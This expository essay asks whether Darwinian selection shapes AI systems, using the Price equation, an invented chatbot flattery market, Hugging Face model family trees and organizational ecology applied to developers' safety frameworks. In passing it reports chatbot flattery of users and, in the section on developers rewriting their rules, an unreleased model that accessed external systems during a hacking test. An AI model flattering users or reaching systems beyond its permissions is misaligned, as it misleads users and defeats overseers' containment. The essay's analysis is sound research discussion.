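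*Gradient descent* is the usual method by which a training program adjusts a model's numbers. For each number, the program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the model's error, and changes it accordingly. Only one version of the model exists at any time, so there are no rival versions that could become more or less common. The versions that other changes would have produced never existed, so the program doesn't select among them, and the change happens within one entity. Keeping the best of many variants, as in the breeder setting, would be selection, even if the resulting model were just as good.

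*An A/B test* compares two versions of a product on real users. Suppose a company gives version A of a chatbot to 1,000 people and version B to another 1,000, then gives everyone the version that brought more people back the next day. This process fits the definition if B wins because of its traits. But if 52% of B's users and 50% of A's came back, B may just have been lucky, since two identical versions would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such tests.

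Customers switching between models is selection among models if they switch because of the models' traits. If a thousand employees move to a new chatbot because their employer got a discount on office software, the models' shares of use change, but not because of either model's traits.

A board's decision to cancel a product may be selection if the directors compare several products and drop the one that performs worst. If the company has only one product and runs out of money, there is nothing to compare. Even in the first case, the directors only remove a product. Aldrich and colleagues call this kind of selection subset selection and distinguish it from generative selection, in which the survivors also give rise to new variants. Complex adaptations can build up only if new variants keep arriving.

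A looser definition could cover all four by counting as selection any case in which something stays because it did better by some standard. This would still exclude pure accidents, such as a fire in a data centre, and changes made without regard to results, but very little else that happens to a commercial product.

Generalized Darwinism also would not help predict which traits spread. For example, gradient descent will strengthen a chatbot's tendency to flatter if the training rewards it, and an A/B test on return visits may favour it. But customers who need their errors caught may leave because of it, and a board may cancel the product after a newspaper reports on it. "Selection favours flattery" could therefore be true of the training and the A/B test but false of the customers' choices and the board's decision, on the same day and in the same company.

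### Could any goal survive?

Some writers defend a much stronger version of the argument. One example is *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to this version, whatever helps to keep itself in existence will accumulate and everything else will disappear, so whatever goal designers give an AI, only what serves survival will remain given enough time and copying. One commenter objected that this reasoning would rule out any stable goal except survival.

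The objection is serious because other goals do last. The habit of having small families spread through Italy and has persisted for generations, even though it reduced people's number of descendants. A defender could answer that the habit will eventually vanish, but no one can check that prediction unless it includes a date.

Goals can also last because somebody corrects departures from them. Suppose altered copies of an AI double in number every week, and inspectors then find and delete 60% of them. Their number changes by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 each week, so they die out even though they keep doubling between inspections. Now suppose one altered copy is harder to detect, and inspectors delete only 40% of its descendants each week. Their number grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each week, and after a year there are about 13,000 of them.

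The strong argument is right about the second case but wrong about the first. The cases differ in their rate of detection, which depends on engineering and security and can't be derived from any principle of variation, inheritance or selection. A defender of the strong argument therefore has to show that inspection will fail.

### What an untestable framework is good for

Aldrich and colleagues say critics could defeat their argument by showing that economies are not complex population systems, that explaining such systems does not require the three principles, or that applying the principles yields nothing meaningful or useful. The first two are hard to show because the terms are defined so broadly. Critics have done best on the third. The framework's supporters have produced few explanations that economists could not have reached without it, though critics have not shown that the framework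 is useless.

A framework can be useful without being testable, as Popper thought Darwinism was. Rana and Singh's checklist for evolvable AI, which roughly restates Lewontin's conditions, is a good example. The framework can also expose a gap in an argument. Suppose a chatbot picks up a deceptive habit from its users, and its developer then trains the next model from scratch on different data. Anyone who predicts that the habit will grow from model to model has to explain how the new model inherits it.

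But the three principles alone cannot predict which traits will spread among AI systems, how fast, or whether selection will outweigh deliberate design. Those predictions require auxiliary theories about training, markets and oversight, and are only as reliable as the evidence for those theories. Hodgson and Knudsen, who defend the principles, make the same point about firms. The fact that Darwinian principles apply to AI is therefore not enough to conclude that it will become selfish.

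## Selection among variants versus change within them

Supporters of generalized Darwinism accept that an industry might change mostly because its members learn, and only slightly because some members outlast others. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call the first kind of change transformational and the second variational. A researcher studying how AI systems change has to distinguish the two.

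Transformational change is change in a population's average that happens because its members change. The stars as a whole are ageing, for example, because each star goes through the same stages, swelling into a red giant and then shrinking to a white dwarf. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck explained the giraffe's long neck in the same way. He thought every giraffe stretched to reach the treetops and passed a slightly longer neck on to its young. Variational change is change in the average that happens because the proportions of different kinds of members shift, while the members stay as they are. In Darwin's explanation, giraffes already differ in neck length, and those with longer necks leave more young.

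Levins and Lewontin knew of no variational historical process except the evolution of living things. That seems too strong, since firms close and languages lose speakers. It also fits badly with Lewontin's remark in 1970 that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. Levins and Lewontin also tied transformation to a fixed sequence of stages that unfolds from within. AI models do not develop like that, because a developer can retrain a model in almost any direction, but the contrast between selection among variants and change within them is useful without the fixed stages.

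Whether a harmful trait spreads through selection among variants or change within them affects what anyone could do about it. If chatbots flatter more each year because developers retrain them that way, persuading developers to train differently would stop the rise. If the cause is instead that users abandon the honest chatbots, a developer that trains an honest one will lose its users, and average flattery will rise anyway.

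### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two kinds of change. For example, in an invented market, three lineages of chatbot account for all chatbot use. A chatbot's flattery rate is the percentage of users' mistaken statements that it agrees with.

| Lineage | Share of use, year 1 | Share of use, year 2 | Flattery rate, year 1 | Flattery rate, year 2 |
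|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 14% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% | 24% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |

Weighting each rate by its lineage's share gives an average of 17% in the first year (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30) and 21.8% in the second (0.4 × 14 + 0.3 × 24 + 0.3 × 30), a rise of 4.8 percentage points.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the equation as

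Δz̄ = Σ (Δqᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (Δzᵢ),

where z is the trait, q is a share and i stands for each lineage in turn. A bar means the average over the population, Δ means a change, a prime (′) marks a value in the second year, and Σ means adding up over all the lineages.

The part before the plus sign, the selection term, multiplies each lineage's change in share by its old flattery rate and adds the results. Lineage A lost a tenth of the market, B stayed level and C gained a tenth, so the term is −0.1 × 10 + 0 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 2.0 points. The average would have risen by 2.0 points if the shares had shifted without any retraining.

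The transmission term, after the plus sign, multiplies each lineage's change in flattery by its new share and adds the results. Retraining raised A and B by 4 points each and left C unchanged, so the term is 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 points.

The two terms always add up to the total change, Σq′z′ − Σqz, because Frank derives them by adding and subtracting Σq′z in that expression and grouping the results.

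Biologists often write the same equation as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Each lineage's growth, w, is its new share divided by its old one, which is 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. Biologists call w fitness, but it measures actual rather than expected success. The covariance, Cov, is positive when lineages with more of the trait tended to grow more, and negative when they tended to grow less. E is an average, so E(w Δz) is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by w.

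Random copying errors usually contribute little to the transmission term. In an example from *Hanging on to the Edges*, children's noses are as likely to be longer than their parents' as shorter, so the differences cancel out. The term becomes large only when offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction.

### Why an identity can be informative

Some critics think the Price equation is useless because it is an identity. They compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of success is to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank has called the equation a mathematical tautology, but he replies that writing a quantity in a new form can reveal relations that were not obvious before.

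A shopkeeper's takings always equal the number of customers multiplied by the average amount each one spends. This is true by definition, but a shopkeeper who knows only that takings rose cannot tell whether more people came in or the same people spent more. Similarly, a 4.8-point rise in flattery could come entirely from retraining or entirely from shifts in the lineages' shares. It could also combine a 6.8-point rise from retraining with a 2-point fall because users moved away from flattering models. The equation can separate these cases because it requires more data than the two averages. Its user must know each lineage's share and flattery rate, and which later models descend from which earlier ones.

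The result describes one year. It does not forecast the next, when users may behave differently, or show why C grew. The selection term would still be 2.0 points if C had grown because phone makers started installing it on every new phone, and not because it flattered users. Frank describes using regression to divide success among several traits. A researcher could use this method to estimate how much flattery predicts growth among equally fast chatbots, but would need far more than three lineages.

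Even the split between the terms is partly a convention. Frank gives another version of the equation that multiplies the changes in share by the new flattery rates and the changes in flattery by the old shares. That version attributes 1.6 points to shifting shares and 3.2 to retraining. The two versions differ by 0.4 points because A lost users and became more flattering at the same time. The difference hardly matters here, but it could matter a great deal in a market where lineages shrink and change quickly. Economists face the same choice when they split an industry's productivity growth this way.

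### Three identical declines

A long, steady trend is not enough to infer selection without doing the arithmetic. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows why with simulated singers. The trait is the entropy of a singer's style, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note. Songs with few kinds of notes and many repeated phrases have low entropy and are easier to learn. Each simulation has 1,000 singers and runs for 20 generations, and every new singer learns from five singers of the generation before.

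In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, and the learners reproduce what they hear without any consistent bias, so the fall in entropy comes from selection.

In another, learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable, so entropy falls without selection.

In the last case, singers of complex songs have prestige and attract more learners, so selection favours complexity. But the learners cannot match their teachers, and they simplify the songs so much that complexity declines anyway.

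The three graphs of average entropy look almost identical, and only the selection term distinguishes them. It is negative where singers of simple songs attract more learners, close to zero where learners choose at random, and positive where complexity brings prestige.

Biologists can usually infer selection safely from a trend towards better design, because the enzymes that copy DNA work in the same way whatever the DNA does, so the transmission term is normally about zero. But people copy songs and stories for their own purposes, and they forget parts, tidy them up and improve them. Darwin thought that short, easy words win a struggle for life among words, but *Hanging on to the Edges* points out that speakers may shorten any word they use often, even if they have never heard anyone else use the short form.

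Experiments suggest that this kind of change can be powerful. In a transmission chain, one person learns something and reproduces it for the next, who does the same. Everyone in the middle has exactly one teacher and one pupil, so there is no selection. Yet within about half a dozen links, random rhythms acquire regular beats and communication systems acquire regular grammar. Because these experiments exclude selection, they cannot show how strong it is outside the laboratory. Nettle also describes a study by Eriksson and Coultas that measured both selection and change, by recording which stories people chose to read and how people altered stories when retelling them. Both processes favoured disgusting content.

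A chart showing that chatbots flatter more every year would therefore not be good evidence that selection favours flattery. Developers might be training more flattery into every model, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-4o in 2025, even while users were moving to blunter rivals, which would parallel the case of the prestigious singers.

Changes of this kind could become much larger if AI systems designed their own successors. Harris (2026) models such systems in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, and derives the Price equation as background. Mutations in DNA are small and random, but one round of AI design could produce a successor that has little in common with its parent. The transmission term could then easily outweigh the selection term.

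### Cultural attraction

When people tend to transform different inputs in similar ways during transmission, the results converge on particular types. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, call these types attractors and the process cultural attraction.

The idea rests on a difference between preserving something and reconstructing it. A student taking notes in a lecture writes a word correctly even if the lecturer misspelled it, whereas a photocopier would preserve the mistake. Similarly, a child who hears people call various things "red" settles on the shade that human colour vision makes most striking, rather than the first shade or the average one. Most people see colours in much the same way, so the meaning of "red" stays stable even though nobody copies it accurately.

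Their numerical example is the word "data", which English speakers took from Latin. Some pronounce it "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". In each time step, every "dar-ta" produces five of its own kind and four of "day-ta", because some listeners convert it to a more English sound. Every "day-ta" produces five of its own kind and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". The two pronunciations are equally good at producing more of themselves, but if "day-ta" begins as one utterance in a thousand, it makes up 86% of utterances after 40 steps. By Price's way of counting, selection favours "dar-ta", since each "dar-ta" leaves nine descendants and each "day-ta" leaves only 5.1.

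Claidière and colleagues regard selection as a special case of attraction, in which almost every item affects only how common its own type becomes. The type that multiplies fastest then becomes the most common. Lewens thinks selection and attraction approaches complement each other, much as biologists need to know both which variants survive and which ones an organism's development makes likely.

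Attraction does not explain anything by itself, as Claidière and colleagues acknowledge. An attractor is a type that tends to become more common, and researchers still have to find out why it does. Calling flattery an attractor for chatbots therefore explains as little as calling it fit. An explanation would have to identify a cause, such as that people who rate chatbots' answers prefer agreement and every developer trains on such ratings.

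The example of "red" also complicates the evidence for inheritance. Suppose two successive models from one developer both flatter users 30% of the time. The newer model may have inherited the habit from the older one's weights or outputs. But both models may instead have learned it from the same people's ratings, in which case the newer model would have flattered just as much if the older one had never existed. The developer could find out by training a new model from scratch with the same raters and none of the older model's outputs.

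### The same numbers with a different unit

The split into 2.0 and 2.8 points assumed that each lineage is one individual. Suppose a researcher instead counts every version as a separate individual with no parent. In the first year the market contains A1, B1 and C1. By the second year A1 and B1 are gone, and two new individuals, A2 and B2, together have 70% of the use. C1, which nobody retrained, has grown from 20% to 30%.

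No individual's flattery rate has changed, so change within individuals now explains nothing. All 4.8 points come from exits, entries and the shift in C1's share, measured against the first year's average of 17%:

- the exit of A1 and B1 adds 2.6 points (0.5 × 7 − 0.3 × 3), mainly because A1 flattered little and had half the market;
- the entry of A2 and B2 adds 0.9 points (−0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 7);
- the growth of C1 adds 1.3 points (0.1 × 13).

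Price's original equation cannot handle A2 and B2, because it requires every descendant to have an ancestor. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith later added a term for newcomers. In Frank's simplified form, newcomers account for 0.9 points and selection among the first year's versions for the other 3.9. At the opposite extreme, a researcher could treat the whole market as one individual, with no rivals to select among.

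| What counts as one individual | Selection term | Newcomers | Change within individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole market | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| A lineage | 2.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| A version with no parent | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Every row describes the same users and chatbots. Someone who wants to show that selection is shaping AI could count versions, while someone who wants to credit or blame developers could count lineages.

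The unit can also be smaller than a released model. Frank shows how to apply the equation again inside each individual. Suppose the developer of A trained twenty candidates that flattered 10% of the time on average, and released the one that test users liked best, which flattered 14% of the time. The 4-point rise within lineage A would come from selection among candidates, as in the breeder setting that Müller and colleagues describe. If a single training run had moved one model from 10% to 14%, the change would be transformational at this level too.

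### Choosing a unit without begging the question

The mathematics cannot settle the choice because, as Frank points out, the equation holds even if somebody assigns descendants to ancestors arbitrarily. Any good reason for the choice has to come from how people make and use the models.

Nettle argues that Darwin's theory needs distinct individuals with countable lines of descent that run one way. Whether A2 descends from A1 is a causal question, and an engineer can often answer it by asking whether A2 would have turned out differently if A1 had been different. If the developer made A2 by training A1's weights further, it almost certainly would have, so calling A2 parentless is a mistake. If a new team built A2 from scratch on new data and kept only the brand, A2 descends from A1 in little more than name.

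The answer may vary with the trait. *Hanging on to the Edges* notes that children learn playground games from other children and science from their teachers, so they have different cultural parents for different things. Likewise, A2's knowledge of chemistry might come from data its developer collected for A1, and its flattery from a new group of raters.

The unit should also match the cause that a claim proposes. If the claim is that users abandon honest chatbots, the relevant individuals are whatever users choose among. If people pick a brand and accept whichever version it runs, they are choosing among lineages, so a forced upgrade from A1 to A2 doesn't mean that A2 outcompeted A1. But if the developer offers both versions and users move to A2 because they like it better, the versions are competing.

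Researchers can protect themselves further by fixing the unit before they see the results and then repeating the calculation with another reasonable unit. In the invented market, the selection term raised average flattery whether the unit is the lineage or the version, but it supplies about 42% of the rise with lineages and 81% with versions. A careful researcher would therefore claim only that the selection term raised average flattery, not that it supplied most of the rise, unless the facts about descent ruled out one of the units.

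Some cases have no clear answer. Two developers may each train their next model on text generated by the other's current model, so each lineage influences the other. If each version is treated as a separate unit, influence runs only one way, because a later version cannot affect an earlier one, but each version may then have a great many parents. According to Nettle, Godfrey-Smith holds that having too many parents amounts to having none.

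Price's method also requires researchers to separate how much an entity contributes to the next generation from how closely its descendants resemble it, which Lewens argues is hard to do in culture. Suppose a new model learns partly from C's outputs and partly from human writing, and flatters less than C does. A researcher could count it as a full descendant of C that has changed, which would lower the transmission term, or as half a descendant, which would lower C's measured success instead.

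### Family trees of open models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees from data they collected on 1.86 million of these models. In the main analysis, a child is a model made by fine-tuning its parent, which means training the parent further for a particular purpose.

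Laufer and colleagues used the models' metadata in place of DNA. This metadata is a short standard description of each model, listing details such as its licence, languages and task. They also compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers explain their models. They did not examine the models' weights or behaviour. Inheritance in this study therefore means that a child model's description resembles its parent's, and a mutation is a difference between the two descriptions.

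Models in the same family resembled one another much more than random pairs did. But siblings were usually more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because two sets of changes separate two siblings and only one separates a parent and child. The children must therefore have departed from their parents in similar ways.

Particular traits showed the same consistency:

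- Licences differed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs. The changes ran mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to more open ones, sometimes apparently against the terms of the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues could rank the 20 commonest licences so that 84% of the changes ran down the ranking, whereas random changes would have allowed little more than half.
- The listed task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of these changes fitted a single ranking.
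- Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and changes ran strongly towards English.
- A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's on average. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

All of these are changes between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term. Open licences could become more common on Hugging Face even if models with open licences attracted no more users or descendants than the rest. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that market pressure and developers' habits lie behind the trends. Part of the pattern may also come from fine-tuning tools, some of which write a model's description automatically. This would make siblings' descriptions similar even if the models behaved quite differently.

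The trees also depend on what counts as one model. Developers often release the same model in several sizes, and Laufer and colleagues treat each size as the founder of a separate family unless Hugging Face records a link. The trees also omit any other descent that nobody recorded.

The study does not calculate a selection term. That would require checking, for example, whether models with open licences go on to have more children or more users. Researchers could use download counts to estimate shares of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of Hugging Face downloads went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models that had undergone further general training and 4% to quantized models, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. How researchers classify about two fifths of downloads would therefore depend on whether they compare lineages or versions. For a trait like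 flattery, they would also have to test parents and children with the same mistaken statements, because a model's licence and language list don't show how often it agrees with its users' mistakes.

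## Organizational inertia as a condition for selection

In the invented chatbot market, retraining supplied more than half of the rise in flattery when the lineage was the unit. If developers had been unable to retrain their models, average flattery could have risen only because some lineages gained users and others lost them. Selection matters most when the members of a population stay the same while conditions change. One school of sociologists believes that organizations are usually in this position.

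Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) offered an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. According to their approach, organizational ecology, a population of organizations changes mainly because new ones start and old ones fail. If a country's readers come to prefer evening newspapers, for example, new evening papers will open and morning papers will close, but few morning papers will become evening papers.

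Hannan and Freeman's reason is structural inertia, an organization's slowness to change its core features relative to the speed at which its environment changes.

### Why reliable organizations resist change

Hannan and Freeman gave the full argument in 1984. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set it out step by step in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* before testing it.

Customers, investors and staff value reliability, sometimes more than efficiency. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle, and on 12 June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for one person. The publicity more than made up for the loss. People also value accountability, meaning that an organization can show how it used its resources and which rules led to a decision. A hospital must be able to show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures, even when a patient does not fully recover.

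To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day. It does this by writing down its goals and standardizing its routines. But staff then have an interest in keeping arrangements that protect their positions, and the routines become hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected this resistance to grow with an organization's age and size.

Hannan and Freeman listed four core features of an organization: stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. Any attempt to change these makes the organization less reliable for a while, which raises the risk of failure. They thought other features could change fairly safely. A university often replaces its textbooks, but it would struggle to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training.

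*Cascading Organizational Change*, a later paper by the sociologists Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, explains how a single decision can disrupt a whole organization. A new rule in one department puts other departments in breach, so they have to change too. After General Motors adopted its decentralized structure in 1920, it had to rework its product policy, its finances and the coordination between its divisions. An organization misses opportunities while it sorts out such problems, and the lost resources make it more likely to fail. *The Fog of Change*, by the same three sociologists, adds that leaders often underestimate these losses, and so begin changes that lose far more than they could gain.

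### Slow compared with what?

Inertia in this sense depends on the environment as well as the organization. Suppose a company needs two years to change its core technology. If its customers' needs shift every ten years, it can adapt and then benefit for eight years. If they shift every six months, its new technology will suit its customers only by luck. Hannan and Freeman thought that in a very uncertain world, the future value of efforts to adapt is essentially random. Such efforts could still supply variation for selection to act on, as mutations do.

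*Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos, 2015) defines speed more exactly, as the distance an organization moves through a space of possible structures divided by the time it takes. It treats age-related inertia as an upper limit on this speed that falls as the organization gets older. Hannan and Freeman compare an organization's speed with that of its environment, so by their definition an organization can also become more inert just because its environment speeds up.

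Schwarz, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *A classification of structural inertia* that an inert firm may fail because it cannot keep pace with its environment. But according to Hannan and Freeman, a firm may fail because it tried to change. With both explanations available, inertia could account for any failure. To rule anything out, a researcher has to say beforehand whether changing or staying the same is riskier, for which changes and over what period.

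### Inertia as a premise and as a result

In the 1977 argument, inertia is a premise. Organizations can change only a little, so selection must account for much of the change in the population. By 1984, inertia is also a result of selection, which favours reliable organizations, and reliable organizations are hard to change.

Suppose an industry has 50 rigid firms and 50 flexible ones. Each year 5% of the rigid firms fail, but 10% of the flexible ones do, because they keep reorganizing. After ten years about 30 rigid firms and 17 flexible ones remain, so the share of rigid firms has risen from 50% to 63% even though no firm has become more rigid.

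Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove that selection raises the median level of inertia over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations join. The effect is stronger when organizations have more intricate designs. The proof rests on assumptions about the losses that reorganization causes, so it is not evidence that real organizations become more inert. In an industry that flexible start-ups keep joining, the median could fall.

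A little initial rigidity is enough for selection to make rigidity more common, so the argument is not circular. But using inertia as a premise about AI developers requires separate evidence that they are slow to change.

### Tests on newspapers, airlines and start-ups

In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett tested the theory on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They estimated the hazard of failure, which is the chance that a surviving newspaper would fail in the next short period. A change immediately raised the hazard, as Hannan and Freeman would expect, but the increase faded with time. A newspaper that survived that period could therefore end up better adapted. Each change also made another change of the same type more likely for a while.

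Kelly and Amburgey's study covers 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. The government controlled entry, exit and prices until it deregulated the industry in October 1978. Kelly and Amburgey counted an airline's core as changed when the airline moved between carrying one product, such as passengers or freight, and carrying several. They also counted purchases and sales of subsidiaries that widened or narrowed its range of businesses.

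They found no significant effect of any of these changes on the risk of failure. But the test was weak and could have missed a considerable danger, because the airlines made only 89 such changes, including only ten of the kind with the largest estimated effect.

Deregulation didn't lead airlines to change strategy more often, and some kinds of change became rarer. Kelly and Amburgey count this against the theory, because they take it to predict more change when the environment changes. But the result could equally support the theory, since failing to change more when the industry is transformed looks like inertia. The failure rate did not rise after deregulation, but many new airlines started, so at least some of the industry's adjustment came from newcomers, as organizational ecology predicts.

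Earlier tests had also given mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey describe a study of voluntary organizations in which changes of service area and sponsor were associated with more failures, but changes of structure and goals were not, even though goals come first on Hannan and Freeman's list of core features. Among Californian savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change were associated with more failures and five were not.

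One proposed remedy was to separate the process of changing from its content, a distinction that William Barnett and Glenn Carroll drew in 1995. A newspaper that becomes a daily may lose money while it reorganizes (the process) and then gain readers because daily papers sell better (the content). According to *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002), the distinction improved the research, but findings still differed on whether the short-term effect of changing was harmful.

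Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from Silicon Valley. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) asked founders of young technology companies what employment model they had begun with, and asked the current chief executives the same question. Of the 154 companies in the survival analysis, 28 later failed. Changing the employment model roughly tripled the hazard of failure, while bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the model made no clear difference.

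The estimate is imprecise because so few companies failed. The data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in the hazard to a ninefold increase. Hannan, Baron and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out an unmeasured factor that led companies both to change their model and to fail.

Beck and colleagues think that unmeasured differences of this sort have distorted much of the research. If thriving firms are the ones that move to larger premises, moving will look beneficial even if it does nothing. They therefore compared each firm's staff growth before and after a change, using data on about 1,370 new firms in and around Munich. In an ordinary comparison, larger premises were associated with about ten percentage points of extra growth a year, but this effect disappeared when each firm was compared with itself. Replacing the chief executive looked harmless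 in the ordinary comparison, but cut growth by about ten points in the within-firm comparison.

This supports Hannan and Freeman if a new chief executive counts as a core change and larger premises as a peripheral one. But firms often replace their chief executive when business is already getting worse, and comparing a firm with itself over time does not separate that decline from the effect of the replacement. The method also cannot test the effect of change on failure, because a firm fails only once.

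Researchers also disagree about which changes count as core. Beck and colleagues treat a new chief executive as a core change, but Kelly and Amburgey call it peripheral in the study of voluntary organizations, where it was associated with fewer failures. If researchers can decide which changes are core after seeing the results, no result can count against the theory. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll concede that limiting the theory to a fixed list of core features "now seems unfounded". They propose looking instead at how much further change a decision sets off. This is an improvement because a researcher could count the affected departments before knowing whether the organization survived.

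Most of these tests concern whether core change is dangerous, but the central claim also requires it to be rare. About half of the Silicon Valley companies had already changed their employment model by the time of the interviews, when none was more than ten years old. Hannan and Freeman's claim therefore looks too strong for young technology companies, the kind most like AI developers.

### Developers that rewrite their own rules

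In Hendrycks's scenario, companies that keep careful checks on their AI lose business to companies that drop those checks. Careless companies will replace careful ones that are inert, but careful companies that can change may survive by becoming careless themselves. A company's safety framework gives some evidence of which is happening. It sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before continuing to train a model or releasing it.

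In April 2025, OpenAI revised its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, adding a clause that said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said it would continue to "use and evolve" it.

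Less than three months later, OpenAI rewrote its rules again. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. Meanwhile, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

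Anthropic has also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders from whom its stricter security measures had to protect a model's weights. The original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the third version, in February 2026, Anthropic no longer made this commitment unconditionally, partly because if one developer paused, less careful rivals could set the pace of development.

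All these revisions are adaptation by surviving organizations. No developer closed and was replaced by one with different rules, so if developers are the unit, the whole change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The reasons for the revisions include new laws, an incident inside OpenAI and expectations about rivals. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's third version allow weaker safeguards, while OpenAI's changes after the August incident strengthened them.

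The provisions about rivals come closest to what Hendrycks predicts, but incentives explain them without selection. An inert developer would have kept its rules and lost customers. OpenAI and Anthropic instead said in advance that their conduct may depend on what other developers do. Common rules could therefore remove one of their reasons for weakening safeguards. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on shared standards and advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

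OpenAI may still have been too slow by Hannan and Freeman's relative definition, because it had to rewrite its rules after the model had reached external systems. A company that revises its framework every few months can therefore still fall behind its own models. But such a lag produces selection among developers only if the slower ones do worse because of it, and OpenAI was able to pause, change its rules and continue.

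These cases do not prove that core change is safe for AI developers. If safety rules are technical procedures, Hannan and Freeman would not expect changing them to be dangerous. If the rules are part of a company's stated goals, the revisions are evidence against the theory, but only weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly. As with the Munich firms that moved to larger premises, their success could hide harm from the changes.

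### Models that cannot change

A released model is far more inert than the company that made it, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains them again. The developer can change the model's instructions or tools within a day, but many of its abilities and tendencies depend on the weights. A population of versions therefore changes largely as organizational ecologists describe, with new versions arriving and old ones disappearing.

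However, the developer usually makes a replacement within months, and often trains it from the old weights. Whether selection among lineages matters then depends on how fast the developer can change a trait compared with how fast users would leave because of it. Suppose an honest chatbot loses 2% of its users each month to more flattering rivals. If its developer notices and needs three months to retrain it, the chatbot will have lost about 6% of its users before it starts to flatter too. Nearly all of its lineage's contribution to the rise in flattery will come from the developer's decision. If nobody could retrain the chatbot, it would lose half of its users in just under three years, and the whole rise would come from selection.

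Some traits of a model can be harder to change than others. Developers can measure how often a chatbot agrees with mistaken statements and retrain it if they dislike the result. But they cannot deliberately correct a habit they have not noticed, and some habits may survive attempts to train them away. Such habits can persist through many versions of a model, which gives users' choices time to make them more or less common.

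Customers can also make a version last. A hospital that has spent a year testing one version may refuse to switch to a newer one, because it values reliability and has to account for its decisions. These are the same pressures Hannan and Freeman believed make organizations inert. The developer can still withdraw the old version, though, as long as it hosts the model.

It has no such power over open weights that other people have downloaded. Some people will retrain their copies, but copies that nobody retrains keep their traits for as long as somebody runs them. If people keep and share the copies that refuse the fewest requests, for example, those copies will become more common even if every developer makes its new models stricter.

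## How strongly markets select among firms

Inertia makes selection possible, but selection also requires that firms with some trait do better than the rest. Economists have often assumed that efficiency is such a trait. Firms that produce more with less should take customers from the others, which should shrink or close. If markets do this reliably, it would be reasonable to expect similar pressure on AI developers. In recent decades, economists have been able to check this assumption about efficiency against the records of thousands of firms.

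### The as-if argument

Armen Alchian gave the assumption an evolutionary form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that businesspeople face too much uncertainty to work out which action would maximize their profit, but that economists can still predict which kinds of firm will last. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later.

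Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He thought firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their profits, because firms that behaved very differently would not stay in business for long. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which grow roughly where they would if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Alchian had claimed only that a firm must avoid losses to survive, just as a traveller needs only enough petrol to keep going.

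Edith Penrose replied to Alchian in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, while firms compete because people start and expand them in the hope of profit. In her view, his argument therefore relied on the motives it was meant to do without. She also pointed out that a firm may change its environment instead of adapting to it. A brewery losing customers to wine could improve its beer, but it could also lobby for a tax on wine.

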